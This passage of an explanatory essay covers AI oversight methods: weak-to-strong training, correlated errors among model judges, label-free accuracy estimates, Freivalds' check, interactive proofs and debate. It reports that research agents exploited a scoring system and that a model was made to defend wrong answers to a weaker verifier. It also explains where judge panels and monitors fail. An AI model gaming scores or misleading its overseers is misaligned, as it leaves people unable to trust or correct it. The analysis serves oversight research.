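Even 0.47 is about double what the human-tuned methods achieved on code. The second method relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgements, which were much worse for code than for maths. Wen and colleagues conclude that how well a method transfers depends on which of the model's abilities it uses.

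One of the agents' methods resembles the long nut on a screw. It keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the strong model's representation of which examples are similar, partly by checking whether an example's closest neighbours have the same label. A random mistake stands out because its label differs from its neighbours' labels. But if the teacher mislabels every long answer in the same way, the neighbours' labels are wrong too, and the wrong label looks reliable. This method scored 0.75.

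### A map of the teacher's mistakes

Another method, which scored 0.78, is closer to error mapping. It estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example and corrects the labels accordingly:

1. It asks the untrained strong model which answer is better, using several wordings and both orders. The average gives a starting probability for each answer, and the spread shows how stable the preference is.
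2. It records how confident the teacher was in its label and whether the strong model agrees.
3. From these features it estimates two rates for each pair of answers, A and B: how often the teacher picks A when A is better, and how often it picks A when B is better. It chooses the estimates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
4. It combines the rates with the starting probability using Bayes' rule and trains the student on the result.
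5. It repeats the estimation with the trained student's predictions, twice.

Suppose the strong model gives A a probability of 0.60 and the teacher picks A. If *t* is the rate at which the teacher picks A when A is better, and *f* the rate when B is better, the new probability for A is

0.60*t* / (0.60*t* + 0.40*f*).

| Teacher on pairs like this one | *t* | *f* | New probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|
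| Usually right | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Little better than chance | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Usually wrong | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

In the last row, the method treats the teacher's vote for A as evidence for B. It can do this because the teacher's error is consistent and has been mapped, like the M5Z's. Averaging more labels from the same teacher would only repeat the mistake.

The engineers at the Bureau of Standards made their map with interferometers and straight-edges, but this method has to use the strong model's preferences, which nobody has calibrated. If teacher and student both favour longer answers, they will agree on many wrong labels, and the method will wrongly record the teacher as reliable on those labels.

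Weak preferences also cause trouble, as they did in this method's production trial on Claude Sonnet 4, where the half-point gain was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as the one that scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 therefore seems not to have had a production trial.

### Students on unfamiliar data

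Just as a map drawn at 20 °C may be wrong in a hot workshop, a teacher that is reliable on familiar data may make new, consistent mistakes on unfamiliar data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, a student trained on those labels was less accurate than its teacher.

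They also tested wildlife photographs from new cameras, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from later years. The average PGR was 0.018, compared with about 0.6 on familiar photographs. On the wildlife photographs, the teacher scored 43.8% and the student 46.8%. The same student reached 94.8% when trained on correct labels, so it was capable of the task, but the teacher's labels did not elicit that ability. The PGR stayed higher on text tasks. On product reviews by people not represented in the teacher's training data, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.50, depending on the pair of models.

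Averaging the labels of three weak teachers raised the PGR on the three image sets to 0.10. Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, raised it to 0.16. RAVEN first trains the student on images where all the teachers agree, then adjusts each teacher's weight as training continues. In most cases the most accurate teacher ended up with the most weight, even though the method had no access to correct labels. But the teachers in this test differed only in their random starting points, and most of the performance gap remained.

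A change in the mix of examples can be enough to stop a student from exceeding its teacher. Cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier may learn to rely on the background. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) analysed a simplified version of this problem in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* Let η₁ be the share of unusual cases, such as cows in deserts, in the teacher's training data, and η₂ their share in the data it labels for the student. The student always beats its teacher given enough labels if the shares are equal, but if they differ, it may fail to do so even with unlimited labels. The gain tends to shrink as (η₂ − η₁)² grows. In their experiments, retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about helped consistently. An overseer can sometimes compare the two datasets before training, but she first has to know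 which differences matter.

### What a high score establishes

A PGR of 0.97, measured against an answer key, is strong evidence that the student improved. The agents' methods did not train on the key, but the agents chose among methods by their scores and could submit as many predictions as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set part of the search. The agents also found ways to exploit the scoring, and the researchers disqualified those entries. The results on maths and code are therefore better evidence than the 0.97 that a method works in general.

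Anthropic hopes that methods developed on tasks with an answer key will later work on tasks without one. The plan is reasonable, and success across many varied tasks would make it more convincing. So far, one method has carried over well to maths and half as well to code, another has failed on code, and the one tried in production made no measurable difference. An overseer could not have told these outcomes apart without an answer key.

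More unlabelled data would not help her, because two different situations can look identical without correct labels, as in Wang's argument about calibration. In Li and Cai's example, three independent quantities, *u*, *z* and *v*, are each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The teacher's answer is 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student can't represent *v*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*.

| Correct answer | Teacher's average squared error | Student's average squared error |
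|---|---|---|
| ½*u* + *v* | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −½*u* − *v* | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Training on the teacher's labels makes things worse in the first case and better in the second.

A modest number of correct labels can be enough to tell whether the student is better than its teacher. Li and Cai show that the number needed depends on the size of the difference, and halving the difference requires about four times as many labels. Certifying the student takes more labels, because it can be much better than its teacher and still not be good enough. To establish with 95% confidence that a student is wrong less than 1% of the time, an overseer would need correct answers to 299 randomly chosen questions, and the student would have to get every one right. The questions would also have to come from the same mix that the student will face in use.

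## What agreement between models can and cannot show

An overseer who has few known correct answers can ask a second model the same questions and see where the two models disagree. Developers already rely on this kind of check when they use language models to grade benchmarks, filter training data and monitor other models. The check resembles rubbing two plates together, but the errors combine differently, so different errors stay hidden.

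### Sums and differences

Plates meet face to face, so a comparison shows the sum of their errors. Judges look at a question from the same side. Suppose two models mark an essay that deserves 60, with errors of *a* and *b*. Their marks differ by

(60 + *a*) − (60 + *b*) = *a* − *b*.

The true mark drops out, so the overseer doesn't need to know it. Unfortunately, any error that the judges share drops out too.

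| Errors | Two plates show *a* + *b* | Two judges show *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|
| +6 and +6 | 12 | 0 |
| +6 and −6 | 0 | 12 |

Adding a third plate reveals opposite errors in the first two, but adding a third judge does not reveal an error that all three share. If the judges' errors are *a*, *b* and *c*, comparing them gives the differences *a* − *b*, *b* − *c* and *c* − *a*. These always add up to zero, so the first two determine the third. Errors of 0, 2 and 5 give the same differences as errors of 10, 12 and 15, and a hundred more judges would not reveal the extra 10 if they all had it.

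A judge without the shared error would disagree with the others, but an overseer who went by the majority would side with the mistake.

### Accuracy from agreement rates

Three judges can reveal a surprising amount if their errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake on a question doesn't make another's more or less likely. Suppose they answer many yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes", and each judge is equally accurate on both kinds. For each judge, let

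*e* = 2 × accuracy − 1,

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. For each pair, let *q* be the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, and with independent errors this works out to

q₁₂ = e₁e₂.

The same holds for the other pairs, so

q₁₂ × q₁₃ / q₂₃ = (e₁e₂ × e₁e₃) / (e₂e₃) = e₁².

Every quantity on the left comes from counting agreements, so the overseer can measure the judges' accuracy without knowing any of the answers. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 62% of questions, 1 and 3 on 56%, and 2 and 3 on 54%. The values of *q* are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. Then e₁² = 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36, so e₁ is 0.6 and judge 1 is right 80% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% for judge 2 and 60% for judge 3.

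Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) prove a more general result in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*. Their method allows for judges that recognise one kind of answer better than the other. It can also estimate the proportion of each kind of answer from the votes of judges taken three at a time. Like the method of Platanios and colleagues, it assumes that most of the judges do better than chance.

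The method needs many questions. With 1,000 questions, the estimate of 80% would typically be off by 6 or 7 percentage points, because small errors in the agreement rates cause large errors in the estimate when judges agree only slightly more often than chance. Halving this error takes about four times as many questions.

### When all three judges make the same mistake

Adding questions does not help if the judges' errors are not independent. Suppose the same three judges all give the same wrong answer on 10% of questions and err independently on the rest. Their accuracies fall to 72%, 63% and 54%, but they agree more often, so *q* rises to 0.316, 0.208 and 0.172, and the formula overstates all three accuracies.

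| Judge | Accuracy from the formula | True accuracy if the shared answers are wrong | True accuracy if they are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 72% | 82% |
| 2 | 76% | 63% | 73% |
| 3 | 67% | 54% | 64% |

In the last column, three judges share the *right* answer on that 10% of questions, perhaps because those questions are easy. The votes would be the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the votes could distinguish the two cases.

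With a fourth judge, the overseer can also compare q₁₂q₃₄, q₁₃q₂₄ and q₁₄q₂₃. If the judges' errors are independent, these products must be equal, because each is the product of all four values of *e*. If the fourth judge is right 75% of the time outside the shared 10%, the products are about 0.060, 0.058 and 0.064. With enough questions, the overseer could tell that the judges were not independent, but not whether they shared mistakes or easy questions.

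### Clocks in the same room

Metrologists do a similar three-way calculation for clocks. Comparing two clocks shows the difference between their errors, so a shared offset disappears. But when the clocks fluctuate independently, the variance of the difference is the sum of their variances. The algebra of the three plates therefore works again, with variances in place of heights:

v_A = (v_AB + v_AC − v_BC) / 2.

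If the three differences have variances of 5, 10 and 13, the clocks' own variances are 1, 4 and 9. *Three-Cornered Hat and Groslambert Covariance* (2018) traces the method to Gray and Allan in 1974.

Comparing two clocks with each other does not reveal fluctuations they share. In *Correlation of Co-Located Hydrogen Masers*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied two very stable atomic clocks in one room in Beijing. Changes in temperature, humidity and magnetic field affected both clocks, and this common fluctuation cancelled when the two were compared. The researchers used optical fibre to compare each clock with others at different institutions, and found that the correlation between the two clocks' fluctuations exceeded 0.8 over periods of about a day.

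Suppose two clocks each have a variance of 4 and the correlation between them is 0.8. The variance of their difference is 1.6. An engineer who had only these two clocks and assumed they were independent would estimate each clock's variance as half of that, or 0.8, which is a fifth of the true value.

Making clocks less alike can make them perform worse. Lau, Pollarolo and Mena-Parra (2026), in *SimpleClock*, tested three cheap clocks that correct themselves using navigation satellites. The clocks could share errors in the satellite data, so in some tests the researchers made two of them ignore certain satellites, so that less than about half of the satellites were in common. The clocks performed worse with fewer satellites to use. An overseer who picks an unusual model for the sake of variety may likewise get a less accurate judge.

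### How often models share mistakes

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

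Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, which marked an answer right if it matched their own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves by accepting mistakes they shared, and underrated more accurate models by rejecting right answers that the judges had missed. A perfect model would score only as high as the judge's own accuracy, while an exact copy of the judge would score 100%.

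Judges that do more than match answers show a similar bias. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to mark written answers as right or wrong. One judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Across 130 models, they too found that mistakes became more alike as capability rose.

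Goel and colleagues found that students in weak-to-strong training gained more when their mistakes differed from the teacher's, though part of this pattern reflected differences in accuracy. On questions that the weak teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the students were right 42% of the time. The ceiling is therefore not a true maximum, because a student can learn from its teacher to answer questions that the ceiling model gets wrong.

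### Nine judges and two votes

Many evaluators use a panel of models and take the majority verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, *k* judges are worth about

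*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13 = 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth less than 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have scored about 94% on the first test. Differences in difficulty between questions explained less than a tenth of the shortfall. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of it, even when Kohli used the correct answers to choose the weights.

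The judges were unanimous on 319 questions and right on 290 of these, or 90.9%. Judges this accurate would almost never be unanimous and wrong if their errors were independent. Some of the 29 shared errors may not be clear errors, since people also disagreed about many of these sentences. But a test in which models chose the better of two answers gave a similar result, with nine judges equivalent to about two independent ones.

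A larger panel can make the overseer more confident without making her much more accurate. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) separates a judge's random noise from its lasting biases. Averaging twelve judges cuts the noise to 29% of one judge's. But if their biases have a correlation of 0.9, averaging the twelve reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. Like Gauge A in the first section, such a panel has good repeatability but poor accuracy.

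### Why pairs of judges do not reveal the worst case

Researchers usually measure shared error in pairs, but pairs do not show how often a whole panel fails together. Consider two panels of three judges who answer four questions:

| Question | Judges who are wrong on Panel 1 | Judges who are wrong on Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

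On both panels, each judge is wrong on two questions and each pair of judges is wrong together on one, so the pairwise statistics are identical. But only Panel 2 has a question that every judge gets wrong.

When every model in a group is wrong, no vote or selection among their answers can produce a correct one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers. On a set of 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 failed on 17, or 5.2%, so no way of choosing among their answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy. Statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on only about 2% of problems.

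Seventeen problems are a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of problems that all 67 models failed runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A wrong answer key, or a grading program that misreads correct answers, would also make all the models appear to fail. Chen had to replace an earlier grader that misread long answers. The pattern also appeared on programming tasks graded by running the code, with all the models failing 7.9% of them.

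The table also shows why avoiding complete failure is not enough. On each question, at least one judge on Panel 1 is right, but the majority is wrong on three questions out of four. To benefit from such a panel, the overseer must be able to tell which judge to trust on each question. Chen tried four automatic methods of choosing a model, and they captured almost none of the possible gain.

### Certifying shared errors without labels

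Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much of this an overseer can detect without correct answers. They had pairs of models judge the same list of claims, and they call it false agreement when both models accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

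false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)].

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce. The second is the extra overlap from making the same mistakes. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get accepted by both. If ρ is 0.3, this rises to about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, reached when the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts.

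To use this formula, the overseer has to know which claims are false. But she can find some shared errors without labels by asking about pairs of complementary claims, exactly one of which is true:

- Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two.
- Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two.

If two claims can't both be true, a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim, even if we don't know which one it is. The share of claim pairs where this happens is a minimum for the rate of false agreement. Unlike the three-judge formula, this minimum doesn't require independent errors.

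The minimum misses consistent errors. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those pairs, both also accept the true claim, so the overseer can certify 6 shared errors. In the other 4, both accept only the false claim. Those answers contain no contradiction, so the overseer can't distinguish them from the answers of two models that agree on a truth.

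Gorbett and colleagues prove that an overseer cannot raise this minimum using the votes alone, and that the only guaranteed maximum is the share of pairs in which both models accept a common claim. If that happens in 90 of the 100 pairs, the overseer can conclude only that false agreement lies between 6% and 90%.

### Fewer mistakes, but no more independence

The researchers applied this to 15 openly available models from five families, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They first used each model's stated answers, adjusting for a strong tendency to say yes. On three of the datasets, covering inference, reading comprehension and film reviews, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. The contradictions certified an error rate of only 2% to 11%. On short factual statements, less than 3% of such claims were false.

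They then read the models' internal states instead, using probes trained on labelled claims. False agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, nearly all because of greater accuracy. The errors were at least as correlated as before, and those that remained were often harder to certify. The probes had learned from both claims in each pair, so they rarely contradicted themselves. On the reading questions, contradictions revealed only 5% of one type of probe's false agreement. In 73% of cases, both probes accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Training a judge to be consistent can therefore remove the evidence of its errors faster than it removes the errors.

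Gorbett and colleagues also tried an older method that, like the three-judge formula, estimates error rates from agreement and assumes independence. They used its estimates to set an upper limit on false agreement. On the film reviews, actual false agreement exceeded this limit for about two-thirds of model pairs.

Choosing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors averaged 0.26 across families and 0.36 within them, but false agreement was 8.9% across families and 9.8% within them. With another type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families. The benefit was small because, according to the formula, only about half of false agreement came from the correlation. The rest came from the models' individual error rates, which a change of family does not improve. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to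 29% between individual pairs, so an overseer would learn far more by testing a particular pair on labelled claims than by checking who made the models.

A reviewer can also choose which agreed claims to check first. If she checked the tenth of them on which the less confident probe was nearest to undecided, she would find errors in about 23% of the claims she checked, compared with 10% for a random selection. Using a more accurate probe was the most effective way to find errors that two weak probes shared, but training that probe had required correct labels.

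### Combining weak verifiers

Although agreement can't certify an answer, it can help an overseer choose one. A model that attempts a hard question 100 times will often be right at least once, but someone has to pick out the right attempt. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025), the researchers used 33 imperfect verifiers to do this. Some were reward models, which score answers, and others were language models prompted to act as judges. The method, called Weaver, has three steps:

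1. It turns each verifier's scores into yes-or-no votes and discards verifiers that are unlikely to be useful, such as those that approve almost everything.
2. It estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often pairs of verifiers vote together, assuming independent errors. Correct answers to 1% of the questions show roughly how often the attempts are right.
3. It combines the votes using Bayes' rule, giving more weight to the verifiers it estimates to be more accurate, and picks the attempt with the highest probability of being right.

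The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, with Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers.

| Way of choosing an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First attempt | 68.4% |
| Most common answer among 100 attempts | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice among 100 attempts | 91.9% |

The method achieves this large gain despite making a false assumption, partly because choosing an answer requires only the right ranking. Suppose ten verifiers, each right 60% of the time, all approve an attempt that started with even odds. If their errors are independent, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%. If all ten are copies of one another, the probability is only 60%. Assuming independence would then make the stated confidence far too high, but this attempt might still be the best of the 100.

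Some shared biases also cancel in a ranking. As Arbuzov points out, a bias that raises every candidate's score by the same amount can't change the winner. But if all of Weaver's verifiers overrate a particular kind of wrong answer, Weaver is likely to choose it. Adding verifiers brought diminishing returns, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to correlated biases on hard examples.

Strong agreement among the verifiers was informative but far from conclusive. *Weaver*, a shorter account of the project by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, reports that individual verifiers were right 43% to 62% of the time on a set of difficult science questions. When at least 20 of them agreed, they were right 91% of the time, much like Kohli's unanimous panels. When they split evenly, they were right 48% of the time. The researchers needed an answer key to calculate these figures.

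The method also worked with smaller models. Weaver reached 70.0% when an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the answers and the verifiers were no larger than that model. This was close to the 71.6% that the 70-billion-parameter model reached by taking its most common answer. The experiment did not test whether the same small verifiers could judge a much stronger model.

### When a second model notices an error

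Two models of similar ability can also catch many of each other's mistakes. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and a second read the answer. They measured how surprised the second model was by

exp[−(1/T) Σ log p_t],

where T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer and p_t is the probability that the second model gave to each one. If it gave every token a probability of 0.5, the result is 2. If it gave each 0.01, the result is 100. One model confidently dated America's entry into the Second World War to 1942, and the second gave that year a low probability.

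The researchers scored this signal by how often it ranks a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the average was 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the first model's own uncertainty. A larger gap in accuracy between the two models did not improve the signal. The best results came from pairs of models of about the same size but from different families. Qwen-7B reached 0.90 when checking OLMo-7B.

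This is compatible with the small benefit of mixing model families in the later study. A second model can expose many of the mistakes it does not share with the first, but still miss a substantial number of the mistakes they have in common.

The signal was less reliable on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, where a second model often has the same gaps in its knowledge. A more accurate second model did help there. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B, which was almost equally accurate, the score was 0.42, slightly worse than chance. Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85 on the same questions.

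In all these experiments, the checking model was at least as accurate as the model it checked. A weak overseer is less accurate than the model she checks, so an answer may surprise her because it is wrong, or because it is right and she did not know it.

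## Checks that are easier than the work: critique, debate and proof

A machinist needs years of practice to make a flat plate, but a beginner can see where marking compound has rubbed off one plate onto another. This check reveals errors of a few micrometres.

Many intellectual tasks are easier to check than to do. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 works. However, an easy check is useful only if errors change its result. Checking a proof's spelling is easier than writing the proof, but a false proof can have perfect spelling. An overseer therefore needs to know both how reliably she can carry out a check and how likely it is to expose an error.

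### Testing a matrix product

For one kind of calculation, the overseer can work out both exactly. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the usual method takes about *n*³ multiplications. Suppose an AI system returns a matrix C and claims that C = AB. The overseer could repeat the whole calculation, but in 1977 the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper test:

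1. She picks a column *r* of *n* random entries, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.
2. She multiplies B by *r*, then multiplies A by the result, which gives A(B*r*).
3. She multiplies C by *r*. If C*r* differs from A(B*r*), C is wrong.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes only *n*² multiplications, so each trial takes about 3*n*². When *n* is 1,000, the full product needs a billion multiplications and a trial needs about 3 million.

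As a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the AI's answer has 13 in place of 12. There are four possible columns *r*:

| *r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Fails |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Fails |

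Any wrong product C fails the check for at least half of the possible columns *r*. If C is wrong, D = AB − C has a nonzero entry *d* in some row *i* and column *j*, and C passes only if D*r* is zero in every row. The possible columns can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in their *j*th entry. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 adds *d* to row *i* of D*r*, so row *i* can't be zero for both columns, and C fails for at least one of them.

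A single trial misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, so 20 independent trials all miss it with probability at most (1/2)²⁰, which is less than one in a million. For the 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the 20 trials take 6% as much work as multiplying them. With exact arithmetic, a correct product always passes.

This guarantee holds however capable the AI is and whatever pattern its errors follow. Unlike the formulas for estimating judges' accuracy from their agreement, this test does not require independent errors. But the overseer must choose *r* after the AI has committed to C. If the AI knew that *r* would be (1, 0), it could put any numbers in the second column of C and still pass.

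### Proofs by questioning

Freivalds' test needs only one message from the AI, the matrix C. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier can ask questions. The protocol must be complete, meaning an honest prover will very probably convince the verifier of a true claim. It must also be sound, meaning no prover, however powerful, has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

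In a well-known example, a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. He will be right every time if the colours differ, but if they don't, he can only guess, and he has less than one chance in a million of guessing right 20 times in a row. By repeating the test, she can become almost certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference.

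*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) points out that an overseer has an extra advantage when the prover is an AI model, because she controls how the model runs. She can return it to an earlier point in the exchange and ask a different question. The rewound model has no record of the first question, whereas a human witness would remember it and could adjust the second answer to fit.

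### A person questioning a language model

Classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check correctly, which people do not. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for human mistakes. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, and *c* the lowest probability that she does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

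*Q* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/*Q* after each pass. She rejects the claim after any failure and accepts it when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest risk she will take of accepting a false claim. With *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.99, *Q* is 0.505. If δ is 5%, the score has to reach 20. Four passes give 15.4 and five give 30.4, so she needs five. Zhang and colleagues prove that her risk stays below δ even if the model adapts its answers to her earlier questions.

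More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail, because the model may give an unusable answer or the person may make a mistake. The researchers illustrate this with 20 × 20 matrices, aiming to accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of right ones. Multiplying the matrices directly is an exact test, but they assumed that a person would get it wrong about 6% of the time, so it missed the first target. Five trials of Freivalds' test met both, accepting 3.3% of wrong products and 91.1% of right ones. With four trials, the test accepted too many wrong products, and with six it rejected too many right ones. The human error rates are assumptions, and direct multiplication would also have met both targets if its assumed difficulty had been halved.

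Random checks do much worse on a conference timetable. A timetable with ten sessions has 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. If it breaks one of them, a random check has a 1% chance of picking that one. Someone who gets 90% of checks right would need 332 random checks to reduce the risk of missing the conflict to 5%, so she would do better to go through the whole list. Freivalds' test is efficient because one wrong number in C affects at least half of all possible trials. In the 1990s, computer scientists showed how to rewrite any formal proof so that a mistake shows up in many places, and a verifier who reads a few random parts will probably find it. Nobody knows how to do this for an ordinary argument in English.

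Without such a test, the verifier must rely on her own knowledge to choose questions and assess the answers. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with models in both roles, drawing partly on experiments from *Trust but Verify* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered multiple-choice questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged its reasoning. The table shows how often Haiku accepted Sonnet's first answer without Sonnet changing it.

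| Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (harder, many subjects) | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |

On the harder questions, Haiku's acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. *Trust but Verify* attributes this to the verifier's lack of knowledge. A stronger verifier, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked GPT-5.5's answers to the same questions and accepted 73% of the right ones and 37% of the wrong ones.

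Zhang and colleagues also had Sonnet deliberately defend wrong answers to the science questions. Haiku accepted 6% of these defences, and 9% when Sonnet was told that it was facing a smaller model, though the difference may be due to chance. These results cover only two strategies, whereas a proof of soundness covers every strategy.

### How debate narrows a dispute

In a debate, a method Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models defend different answers, and a weaker model or a person decides between them. Having a second model helps the judge find the part of an argument worth checking.

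Suppose two models add up the same 1,024 numbers and get different totals. The judge asks each for the sum of the first 512. If these sums differ, the dispute is in the first half; otherwise it is in the second. The judge keeps halving the disputed part in this way, and after ten steps the models disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. A model whose figures are all correct will always win. In theory, debate between ideal debaters lets a judge with limited computing time settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it directly would take enormously long.

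The method can fail if neither model is right. If both misread the same number, they don't disagree about it, so the judge never checks it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* objects that debate in effect gives the judge a powerful model on her side, but that she needs oversight most when she can't trust any model.

A dishonest debater can also give a long argument with a mistake its opponent can't locate, even if the opponent knows that the conclusion is false. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only moderate computing power and a dishonest one gains nothing from vastly more. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives protocols that use a single prover and have guarantees of this kind.

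These protocols can include human judgement by treating a task as a calculation that sometimes has to consult a person. For instance, if a model claims that none of 500 letters is offensive, its opponent can point to one letter, and the person then has to read only that one. But as Zhang and colleagues note, the theory treats the person's verdict as correct by definition. If she misses an insult because she doesn't know the slang, the guarantee doesn't cover her mistake.

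### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, and a critic running on the same model argued that it was right or wrong. A weaker model then judged the answer. The paper compares this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer with no critic. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

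The last two columns of the table show how often the judge worked through the problem for itself when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge verified, consultancy | Judge verified, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
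| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

A simpler prompt reduced the first gain to 7.3 points, and the last two figures could be due to chance. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was on its own, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage and the judge tended to summarise its argument instead of testing it. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were missing in the same pairings, and there were only five pairings, the experiment can't show how much each one matters.

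The judges that benefited did so mainly by approving fewer wrong answers, and their scores ended up within three points of the critic's own. Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique, since removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged.

Elasky and colleagues also measured whether checking is easier than solving. The strong models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but correctly judged 76% to 91% of proposed answers. This comparison overstates how much easier checking is, because tossing a coin would get about half of the verdicts right and solve none of the problems. The gap was also large in the two pairings where debate failed. Whether the critic beat the judge was a better predictor of whether debate would work, and Elasky and colleagues recommend testing this before relying on debate. The test requires problems with known answers.

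### People as judges

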